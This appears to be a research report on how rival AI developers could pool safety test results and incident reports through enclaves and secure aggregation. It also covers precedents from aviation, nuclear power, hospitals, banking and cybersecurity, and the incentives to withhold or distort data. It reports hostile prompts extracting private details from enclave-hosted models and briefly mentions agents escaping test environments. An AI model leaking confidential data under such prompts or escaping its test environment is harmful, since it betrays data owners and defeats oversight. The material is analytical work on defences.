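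*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a version for commercial AI services. The developer has to fix the weights when it publishes the commitment, so it can't choose different ones later to suit a result. If the developer also supplied proofs with its answers to customers, anyone could check that the answers came from the model that was tested.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes an alternative that checks only one path through the model's calculations, which takes less computation. An evaluator can verify that path in about 12 milliseconds, but the check reveals some of the weights and can miss cheating elsewhere in the calculations.

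Hiding both the questions and the weights without an enclave requires secure multi-party computation, which is still very slow for language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the six million tokens would take about 57 years.

### From one developer to six

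Each of the 2026 tests had one developer and one evaluator, and the evaluator learned the result. To turn this into a pool, several developers would have to run the same benchmark in their own enclaves and release only combined figures. With six developers, it could work like this:

1. The developers and the benchmark's owner agree on the test code, including the grader, the number of attempts and the rule for refusals.
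2. Each developer loads its model into its own enclave. The owner checks all six attestations and sends every enclave the same prompts.
3. Each enclave counts the harmful answers and disguises the count with masks that cancel in the total.
4. When all six have finished, the enclaves release the disguised counts, and the owner adds them up.

This would solve much of the comparability problem, because the attestations would show that every model took the same test under the same conditions. A developer also couldn't enter a lower number, since the agreed program does the counting.

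Separate enclaves would keep the code review manageable. If all six models shared one enclave, each developer would have to worry about the hidden code of the other five. Each of the 21 pairs among the six developers and the owner would have to agree on what was acceptable. With separate enclaves, only six pairs, each made up of the owner and one developer, would have to review each other's code.

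The timing of the release also matters, because developers who saw their own counts first could withdraw if the results were bad. Even if all the counts were released together, a developer could estimate its score from the public practice prompts and decide not to join. A developer could also switch off its enclave during the test, but the others would notice that its count was missing.

The pool would have to give up human grading, because anyone who read the answers would learn how each model had done. Removing the developers' names might not help, since an experienced grader may recognize a model by its style. An automatic grader would have to run inside the enclaves, even though in the institutes' joint tests such graders often disagreed with human graders. The owner could test the grader beforehand on answers from a public model, but it might still grade some of the six more harshly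 than others, and nobody could detect this from the total.

Enclaves also don't stop five developers from subtracting their own counts from the total to find the sixth's. Hiding each developer's own count from it would prevent this, but then the developers wouldn't know whether their models needed fixing.

### Letting a model read the incident reports

Secure aggregation doesn't help with written accounts of incidents, and private set intersection finds only exact matches. Duddu and He propose having a language model inside an enclave read the private texts and release only an answer. For example, six developers could submit their incident reports and ask which kinds of failure all six had seen, even if each developer had described the failures in different words.

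The experiments ran three tasks on an H100, using models with seven to nine billion parameters. In the first, the model answered questions about one party's private document. In the second, it named the categories that several parties' collections had in common. In the third, it answered questions from a private database.

A model running in an enclave can still reveal secrets in its answers. Without further protection, hostile prompts extracted sensitive details from the models in 49% to 100% of cases. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This reduced the leaks to between 0% and 4%.

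That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for a pool of rivals. If 2% of hostile questions succeed, independently of one another, a member that asks 100 of them has an 87% chance of learning something it shouldn't. The pool would have to limit the number of questions, or allow only questions that every member had approved.

The true leak rate could also be higher, as Duddu and He note, because they counted as sensitive only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic tool had found. A developer would care more about a sentence that explains how its safeguards failed, and such a sentence may contain none of these.

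Low accuracy is another weakness. On the shared categories, the protected models scored 0.64 to 0.69 out of 1, on a measure that penalizes both missed categories and wrong ones. The texts were short Wikipedia summaries in 14 broad categories, and incident reports would probably be harder to sort. Larger models might do better, but Duddu and He didn't test any.

The method is fast enough for a small pool. Answering a question about one document took two to three seconds, checking the answer took another nine, and rewriting it, if necessary, took 29. The model reads every record in the database for each question, so that the server's operator can't tell which ones were relevant. At two to three seconds per record, 1,000 incident reports would take roughly half an hour to an hour.

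The enclave also signs a statement that links each answer to hashes of the inputs and the model, so a member can later check which model processed its reports.

A pool could use this to find out which developers should talk to each other. If the model's output showed that two developers had seen agents escape from a test environment in similar ways, the developers could exchange the details under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. A developer that hadn't yet had such an incident would still need a warning it could act on, and a more useful warning would have to reveal more about what went wrong.

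## How have rivals in other industries shared safety data?

Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals, banks and chemical companies have shared safety data for decades, almost always without cryptography. Usually an operator reads the members' reports and promises to keep the members' names secret. Access to the reports lets people investigate what went wrong and write warnings, which secure aggregation doesn't allow. But members have to trust the operator and anyone who might force it to disclose information.

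### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 to collect reports of near misses like United's. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying and helps pay for it. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, the FAA realized that people wouldn't trust a system run by an agency that could punish them.

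A pilot who accidentally climbs above an assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which removes the pilot's name from the report and returns a dated receipt. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. A federal regulation also stops the FAA from using the report itself to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents.

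Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now file more than 10,000 reports a month with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, gives a total of over 2.3 million. NASA's analysts read the reports, alert the FAA and others to hazards, and publish lessons. Because individuals file the reports, an airline can't block one that embarrasses it. A similar system for AI could accept reports from engineers as well as from their employers.

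The reports are much less useful for estimating how often something happens. Pilots have the most reason to report mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway, because those are the ones they may need immunity for. The encyclopedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that the reports are not a statistically valid sample, though people often treat them as one. Most of the evidence that ASRS prevents accidents consists of NASA's own examples of reported hazards.

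Reading every report also takes staff. InvestigateWest once wrote that about ten part-time experts reviewed each one within three days. Linda Connell, the system's director at the time, told the outlet that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records.

### Flight data and the Washington collision

Aircraft continuously record their speed, height and position, which can reveal problems that pilots don't notice and so can't report. Since 2007, airlines have pooled these recordings, along with their employees' safety reports, in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA funds the program, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed. The National Business Aviation Association calls MITRE a trusted third party (NBAA, 2017). Federal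 rules generally prevent the FAA from punishing airlines based on recordings they share voluntarily, and let it keep such information from the public.

The FAA (2021) told Congress that ASIAS began with only a few airlines and faced considerable challenges. It now has 45 commercial airlines and 161 general aviation and on-demand operators, according to ASIAS. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their safety performance with an anonymous industry norm.

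ASIAS's first study, of cockpit warnings about approaching terrain, led a joint government and industry team to adopt three safety measures. The pooled flight data can't have caused the 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents that the same team reported. ASIAS's *History* shows that the team reported it in 2007, the year ASIAS began.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. ASIAS had started studying midair collision risk in 2008, and the data near this airport already pointed to a serious hazard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that airplanes and helicopters had come within 1,000 feet of each other there 4,067 times between January 2018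 and February 2025, including 348 times within 500 feet.

Before the crash described in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), few of the people who needed safety data about helicopters near the airport had it. The investigation found that reporting systems had received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters there, but the Army's own system contained none. Army crews rarely took part in voluntary reporting, and the Army had no program for analysing its helicopters' flight data. On the route where the collision happened, 49% of helicopters had exceeded the altitude limits at least once.

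The industry also had no standard definition of a close encounter. One system counted 390 a month, using limits of one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Another counted 65.6 a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 feet. ASIAS produced its own estimates after the crash, but the first ones conflicted with later ones.

More sharing would probably have helped the Army, but the FAA already had much of the data. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA didn't analyse it well enough or act on it in time. The FAA also didn't act on recommendations from local controllers who had raised concerns about known conflict areas. Price adds that controllers feared retaliation for raising safety issues. The FAA expected airlines to share hazard information with outsiders, but its guidance didn't set the same expectation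 for its own air traffic organization.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million, so they pay nearly $5 million each on average.

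Each plant sends INPO data on its equipment, power output and events. INPO's teams, which include employees of other utilities, also visit each plant about every two years. About 650 of these employees were due to help with short assignments in 2025. The teams compare the plant with the industry's own standards, which often go beyond the law. The plant gets a written report, an overall score and help with its problems. It also gets accounts of events at other plants, with recommendations for preventing similar ones.

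Members keep this information from the public, but they know a good deal about one another. As of 2010, INPO's president revealed every plant's grade to the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting, and executives whose plants had poor grades had to explain themselves.

A poor grade can also raise a member's insurance premiums, because INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer. As of 2010, the insurer required plants to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. If a member refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO can raise it with the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

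INPO has no legal authority, but it can use the NRC's. When it finds a violation, it tells the utility to report it to the NRC, and if the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly complained about Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where employees had slept on the job. After the NRC shut the plant down, INPO harshly criticized the owner's plan for reopening it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

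The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on its members' promises to keep its reports confidential and not use them in lawsuits. It has no special privilege in court like the one Congress gave hospitals. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold INPO's reports from the public because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

There is decent evidence that nuclear plants improved, but it is harder to show how much INPO contributed. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes MIT research from 1998 that used a model to estimate INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. However, the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO itself reports a median capability factor (roughly, the share of possible output a plant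 is able to produce) of over 93%.

INPO's accounts of recent progress are less consistent. It wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for precursors of more serious ones, by 2030. In its chapter in the NRC report, dated January 2025, INPO called this goal challenging. A year later, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) quoted an INPO executive as saying that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both could be true if the early targets were easy, but neither gives the number of events.

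Private warnings can also displace public ones. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the NRC had decided not to issue about 12 safety notices over two years because INPO had already warned the plants. One of these notices would have covered relief valves that workers had set wrongly at three plants. The plants still got the warnings, but INPO's, unlike the NRC's, were not public. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

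Camacho reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to reduce inspections, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of its planned changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh also called the process used by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO membership is voluntary, and many new reactor companies have yet to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot program, only one takes part in INPO's program for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hopes to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Newcomers may see INPO as more red tape, and they worry about revealing their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them.

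### A legal privilege for hospitals

When a hospital investigates its own mistake, a patient's lawyer would want to read the findings. In 2005 Congress therefore gave hospitals a privilege for reports they send to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), which analyses errors and near misses and advises hospitals on how to prevent them. Courts generally can't order a hospital or PSO to hand over these reports. The privilege doesn't cover patients' medical records, because hospitals have to keep those anyway.

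The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality approves patient safety organizations (PSOs) and runs a national network of databases. A PSO knows which hospitals its reports come from. It sends its data to one of the agency's contractors, the PSO Privacy Protection Center, which removes identifying details before passing the data to the network.

The local part of this system seems to work reasonably well. *Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO and that nearly all of these found it valuable. This is better evidence than the PSOs' own claims, but hospitals' satisfaction doesn't show whether fewer patients were harmed.

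Much less information reaches the national level. In the same review, HHS OIG found that 31 of 74 PSOs (42%) couldn't contribute to the national databases because they didn't use the agency's standard reporting formats. PSOs differ in size, so the share of incidents missing may not be 42%. A standard format makes reports easier to combine, but adopting it is extra work for a PSO that already has its own system, and most of the benefit goes to others. Hospitals also can't pass on events they never record. ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that federal inspectors found hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm.

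States often require hospitals to keep incident reports, and it isn't always clear whether the federal privilege covers them. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that hospitals couldn't use the privilege to withhold reports that state law required. In 2025, 20 years after Congress passed the law, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* found that continued uncertainty about the privilege made some hospitals reluctant to share data for national learning. It also criticized PSOs and hospitals for not working meaningfully with patients and their families.

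A similar privilege for AI incidents would have to state clearly how it applies to reports that developers must already submit to California or the EU. Otherwise, lawyers could spend years arguing over which copy of a report the law protects.

### Losses that banks can't learn from alone

Banks lose money through fraud, failed computer systems, lawsuits and employees' mistakes. A single bank may have suffered very few large losses of a given kind, so its own records are a poor guide to the losses it could face. In 2002, ten financial institutions founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange (ORX) to share data on such losses anonymously, according to *ORX*, a profile in Risk.net.

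Members own ORX and report their losses to it every quarter, using shared definitions. ORX removes the names and returns the data, which members use to compare themselves with their peers and estimate how much capital they need. Members rely on contracts and anonymity and have no special legal privilege.

Five years after its founding, ORX had 36 members and a database of 63,554 loss events costing €21.8 billion, an average of about €343,000 each, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. The association now has more than 140 firms, including insurers and asset managers, according to its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026). ORX says its banking and insurance databases contain more than €500 billion in losses.

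Regulation gave banks a reason to join. International rules from 2004, known as Basel II, let large banks calculate their own capital requirements for these risks, but only if their models took other institutions' losses into account. Later Basel rules dropped this option, but ORX still operates, which suggests its members find other uses for the data.

Firms also have to contribute data if they want everything that ORX produces. For example, only members who submit insurance data can read ORX's *Data Pack* (2026), a quarterly summary of insurance losses.

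The evidence that sharing data through ORX improves safety comes mainly from ORX's own claims. Its 2026 summary reports that banks had their lowest losses in five years, although the severity of one type of event tripled. Losses might have fallen because banks learned from one another, because courts imposed fewer large penalties, or by chance.

Anonymity also offers less protection when a loss is famous. In January 2008 Société Générale announced that one trader had cost it €4.9 billion. That is more than a fifth of what all 36 ORX members had lost in five years, so anyone in banking would recognize such a loss in a database even without the bank's name. ORX can tolerate this because most of its entries are ordinary. In a pool of six AI developers, members could probably recognize many of the serious incidents.

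### Cyber warnings that fewer organizations wanted

Cybersecurity has two main kinds of pool in the United States. Staff at sector sharing centers, or ISACs, pass on warnings within an industry. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA launched in 2016, distributes technical warning signs, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Software reads these directly, so a participant can block an address without anyone reading a report.

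Sector centers that share warnings about cyberattacks have staff who know the industry, and members can choose how widely others may pass on a warning. The standard labels range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The evidence that the centers prevent attacks comes largely from the centers and their members. Some centers have relied on government money. In September 2025 CISA ended its funding of the center for state and local governments, and the center then began charging membership fees.

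CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program is free. CISA removes contributors' names unless they agree to be identified, and the 2015 cyber-sharing law limits their legal risk. Even so, participation fell 56%, from 304 organizations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of indicators they shared fell 93%. The average per participant therefore fell about 84%, so the loss of members explains only part of the drop in indicators. CISA attributed some of that drop to one federal partner that had stopped sharing, which suggests that the system depended heavily on a few large contributors.

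AIS had problems before participation fell. In an earlier review, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) found that AIS had gained participants but that only a limited number of them shared indicators. An organization could receive the feed without contributing to it, so it had little reason to do the extra work. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024) reports that the inspector general also found the information wasn't always good enough to identify and stop threats. An internet address shared without explanation may belong to an attacker or to an innocent company whose server the attacker has taken over, and blocking it could do more harm than good.

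Organizations left Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the US government's system for exchanging cyber threat data, even though it had a clear legal basis, protected contributors and charged no membership fee. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promised to revive it, but DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency still hadn't settled how it would continue the system if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired.

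### Responsible Care without enforcement

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies everywhere faced public anger, and the industry responded with Responsible Care, a program that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it a few years later. Member companies promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public. The program was more a shared promise to improve than a pool of incident data, but it tested whether rivals would improve without enforcement.

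King and Lenox studied the early years of the American program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that they had used a sample of 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and product type. The newspaper's article, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), reported that members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. In some later comparisons of individual plants, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members'.

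These results don't prove that joining made companies worse, because those with the most to hide may have been the keenest to join. Membership improved their public image and required little of them. Lenox (2004) calls this adverse selection in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The association could expel a company for breaking the codes, but the threat meant little unless the association checked what members did and was willing to expel them.

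The program may still have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced how much the harm from members' accidents spread to other chemical companies. Companies benefit when the public is less likely to blame all of them for one company's accident, even if there are just as many accidents. A safety pool can serve the same purpose, so its popularity with members is weak evidence that it improves safety.

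The association has since added outside certification, and the American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance* states that members have reported environmental and safety figures for more than 20 years. The early studies therefore shouldn't be used to judge today's program. But the evidence that the reporting improves performance is only the association's own claim.

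### Where sharing lasted

The cases compare like this:

| Pool | Who can see names | What contributors get | Legal protection | Evidence of benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, until it removes them | Limited immunity and published lessons | Limits on the FAA's use of reports | Mostly NASA's own examples | Counts of reports aren't rates |
| ASIAS | The airline itself; MITRE holds de-identified data | Comparison with an industry norm | Limits on punishment and publication | Specific safety measures | Known risks near Washington went unaddressed |
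| INPO | INPO, the insurer and, for grades, other members | Inspections, warnings, help and lower premiums for good grades | Contracts; the NRC may withhold its reports | MIT's 1998 model and INPO's own figures | Private warnings replaced some public ones |
| PSOs | The hospital's PSO | Analysis and advice | Federal privilege | Hospitals find them valuable | 31 of 74 couldn't supply the national databases |
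| ORX | ORX, until it removes them | Other firms' losses | Contracts | Mostly ORX's own claims | Famous losses are recognizable |
| Sector cyber centers | Usually the center's staff | Warnings and expert help | The 2015 law | Mostly the centers' own claims | Some depended on government money |
| AIS | CISA | The same feed as non-contributors | The 2015 law | Auditors found uneven quality | 56% fewer participants in two years |
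| Responsible Care | The trade association | A better reputation | No special protection | Early members improved more slowly | Little enforcement |

A shared reputation helped several of these pools to start, because airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies can all lose business when somebody else has an accident. But members of Responsible Care shared a reputation too, so that isn't enough to make members improve. A shared reputation can also tempt a company to stay out. Nash points out that companies can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits without joining, and a reactor startup likewise benefits if INPO prevents accidents at other companies' plants.

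Where sharing lasted, contributors usually got something that others didn't. Pilots got immunity, banks got one another's loss data, and well-run nuclear plants got lower insurance premiums. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), by contrast, gave the same feed to everyone, including organizations that never contributed. A small return may be enough if reporting is easy. Pilots who send a short account to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) get protection that could save their careers, while a hospital whose patient safety organization (PSO) uses the wrong format may get no benefit from the national databases.

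People were also more willing to report to a body that couldn't punish them. NASA can't suspend a pilot's licence, MITRE can't fine an airline, and a PSO can't close a hospital. A pool can still have the sanctions that Responsible Care showed were necessary, if members face them for leaving a problem alone and not for reporting it. INPO comes closest to this. It receives frank information because it isn't the regulator, but a utility that ignores its advice may face higher premiums, angry fellow executives and eventually the NRC. Reporting to INPO still carries some risk, since a plant that admits to serious problems may get a lower grade and a larger insurance bill.

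Outside pressure often came from an organization that could withhold money or permission. Regulators could shut a nuclear plant, and insurers could refuse to cover it. Under Basel II, a bank needed outside loss data before supervisors would let it use its own model. Voluntary pools in these industries worked alongside mandatory rules, so their success is poor evidence that voluntary sharing could replace regulation. There are too few cases to tell which conditions mattered most, especially since the strongest pools had several at once.

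Someone also has to be responsible for acting on a pool's findings. The FAA had thousands of records of close encounters near Washington, but the records didn't reach the Army, and the FAA didn't do enough with them. INPO checks whether plants have carried out its recommendations, which is one reason it needs about 375 people. A pool with only a shared database would be much cheaper, but it could easily fail as the FAA did.

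INPO is probably the most useful precedent for frontier AI developers because it is also a small pool. With only 22 members, anonymity would have been difficult, and the utilities instead shared grades among their chief executives and kept them from the public. AI developers would find this harder to accept. Most utilities don't compete for the same customers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, and a leaked bad grade could help a rival win business. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that could charge more for a bad grade, or federal regulator that could shut them down the way the NRC can shut down a reactor.

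## What do members gain by withholding or distorting?

A developer that expects a bad grade can avoid one without leaving the pool. It can contribute nothing, contribute only the results that make it look good, adjust a number slightly in its favour, or submit large numbers of worthless reports. These four behaviours benefit different people, and some are much easier to notice than others.

### Four ways to weaken a pool

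A member that contributes nothing saves staff time and keeps its weaknesses secret while still receiving everyone else's warnings. This is free-riding on the members that do contribute. Other members can easily notice a missing contribution if everyone owes the pool something on a known date. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, so the institute knew what it hadn't received. Missing incident reports are harder to notice because nobody knows how many incidents to expect. A developer that reports none for a year may have been careful or lucky, or may have withheld reports, and with secure aggregation the pool's operator can't even see that it reported none.

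A member that contributes only flattering results protects its reputation. If regulators are watching the pool's total, each failure it omits also makes the other members look safer, so they have little reason to complain. The people most likely to notice the omissions are the member's own staff and any outside evaluators who know which tests it ran. An auditor who checked only the submitted results would find nothing wrong, since they are all genuine.

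Understating failures has the same benefits as withholding results. A developer with nine failures can report seven, or choose a lenient grader that finds only seven. An operator with access to the logs could catch the false report, but the developer could defend the lenient grader as a reasonable choice.

Flooding the pool with trivial reports helps a member that has to contribute to get access, or that wants to bury an embarrassing report. Anyone who reads the reports will notice, but reading them takes a lot of time. If only 20 of 2,000 reports are useful, and each report takes 15 minutes to read, finding the useful ones takes 500 hours. The open-source software project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after its maintainers had lost a lot of time to worthless ones, many of them written with AI. A pool that required a quota of reports from each member would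 encourage members to submit worthless reports too.

Members can also distort a pool by adding easy trials. A developer with 10 failures in 1,000 difficult trials can add 9,000 trials on harmless questions, which lowers its failure rate from 1% to 0.1%.

### Free-riding on a rival's work

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that share what they learn from spending on security. In a simplified version of their model, two firms would each spend $10 million a year without sharing. When they share, each dollar one firm spends is worth 50 cents of spending to the other. Each then needs to spend only $6.67 million, because half of the other's spending supplies the remaining $3.33 million.

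Now suppose Firm B stops sharing but keeps receiving. Firm A gets nothing from Firm B and goes back to spending $10 million. Half of that spending benefits Firm B, which can cut its own spending to $5 million. Withholding saves Firm B another $1.67 million and costs Firm A $3.33 million. If Firm A also stops sharing, both spend $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing can benefit every firm, but that firms will free-ride unless something rewards them for contributing.

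The model assumes that one firm's knowledge protects another's systems. This is more true of jailbreaks, which often work on several developers' AI models, than of test scores. A rival's scores are for a different AI model, so a developer still has to test its own and gains less by free-riding. The model also leaves out competition for customers, a serious omission for AI developers.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) added competition in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms sell similar products, decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Customers value security, but a firm that shares may suffer if the information leaks.

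In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, close rivals gain the most from sharing, because better security lets both firms sell more without cutting prices, and this matters most where price competition is fiercest. Large firms also gain more than small ones. More sharing goes with more spending on security in this model, whereas firms in the earlier model spend less on their own security once they share.

That sounds encouraging for frontier AI, where a few very large firms sell similar products, but the result depends on customers noticing security and paying for it. If customers choose an AI system mainly for its abilities, or just switch developers after an incident, a developer can profit from a rival's failure and has less reason to prevent it. The model also assumes that whatever a firm shares is true.

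### Agreeing to share, then lying

In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem*, Ziv (1993) dropped the assumption that firms share information honestly. The firms in the model make the same product, and each knows its own production cost but not its rivals'. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms sell at a price, in dollars, of 100 minus their combined output. Each firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be $25 or $55. If they keep their costs secret, each earns $456 on average. If they reveal their costs honestly before deciding how much to make, the cheaper producer makes more, the more expensive one makes less, and each earns $525 on average, so both would sign an agreement to share.

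However, a firm whose cost is $55 now has a reason to claim that its cost is $25. A rival that believes this will expect strong competition and produce less, which keeps the price up. The firm earns $250 on average by lying and $125 by telling the truth. A firm whose cost really is $25 makes the same claim, so the rival learns nothing from the claim and the agreement is worthless.

These results depend on details such as whether firms are unsure about costs or demand. Gal-Or showed in 1985 that similar firms unsure about demand prefer not to share at all, even when everyone would be honest.

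AI developers wouldn't be reporting production costs, so the example doesn't show which way they would lie. A developer might claim excellent safety results so that rivals expect an early launch, or poor ones so that rivals relax. Ziv's basic model also assumes that nobody can check a claim and that lying has no consequences. But developers deal with one another repeatedly, their employees move between companies, and a false report could lead to a lawsuit. Leaving something out is much less risky than inventing a number, so it is probably the more common problem.

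### How banks moved LIBOR

LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate) was a benchmark interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. The dollar panel had 16 banks for most of the 2000s. To keep outliers from moving the result, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the middle eight.

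Suppose the 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight run from 3.05% to 3.12%, so LIBOR is 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the administrator discards its submission as one of the four lowest, but 3.04% moves from the lowest four into the middle group. The middle eight now run from 3.04% to 3.11%, and LIBOR falls to 3.075%.

The false number was not included in the average, but it still lowered the rate by 0.01 percentage points. On $100 billion of contracts over three months, that is worth $2.5 million. If the banks at 3.10% and 3.11% had told the same lie, the rate would have fallen three times as far.

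Trimming limited the damage from extreme submissions. Submitting 0% would have had the same effect on the trimmed average as submitting 3.00%, but it would have lowered a plain average of all 16 submissions by almost 0.2 points. The false submission of 3.00%, however, would have lowered the plain average by only 0.0075 points, less than it lowered the trimmed average.

In June 2012 Barclays settled with British and American regulators. They found that its traders had asked the employees who submitted the bank's interest rates to raise or lower them to benefit the traders' positions, and had also coordinated with traders at other banks. During the financial crisis, Barclays had also submitted low rates because each bank's rate was public and a high one suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it.

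Publication also helped people find the problem. In 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* compared the submissions with the cost of insuring the banks' debts against default and found that some looked too low. Hiding the individual numbers would have removed one reason to lie but made the lies harder to detect. As a compromise, the Wheatley Review, which the British government commissioned, proposed in 2012 that each bank's submissions be published after three months.

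Trimming would do even less for a small safety pool. If the pool discards the highest and lowest counts from the six labs with 2, 3, 4, 4, 8 and 19 incidents, the remaining four average 4.75. If the lab with 8 reports 0, the trimmed average falls to 3.25. In both cases the pool discards the 19, the count its members most need to know about.

### The best of 27 models

The clearest measured case of selective publication in AI involves popularity scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the scores they liked. In one month before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private versions there.

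Reporting only the best score is misleading even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer runs a safety test of 1,000 prompts on each of 27 versions, and all have a true failure rate of 1%. The versions will average 10 failures each, but the luckiest will typically have about four. The developer can then report a failure rate of 0.4% without altering any results.

If the versions really differ, picking the best is sensible product development, and the developer deserves part of the better score. A fresh test of the chosen version would show how much of the improvement was luck. Chatbot Arena couldn't guarantee that customers received the version on its leaderboard.

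Some of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard, and they say their experience there prompted the research. The site's organizers disputed parts of the study. The basic problem exists whoever is right about the details, because anyone who can test privately and withdraw a score can use chance this way.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer publishes with what it knows. METR could in 2026, because Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace.

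METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic added in the private version that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

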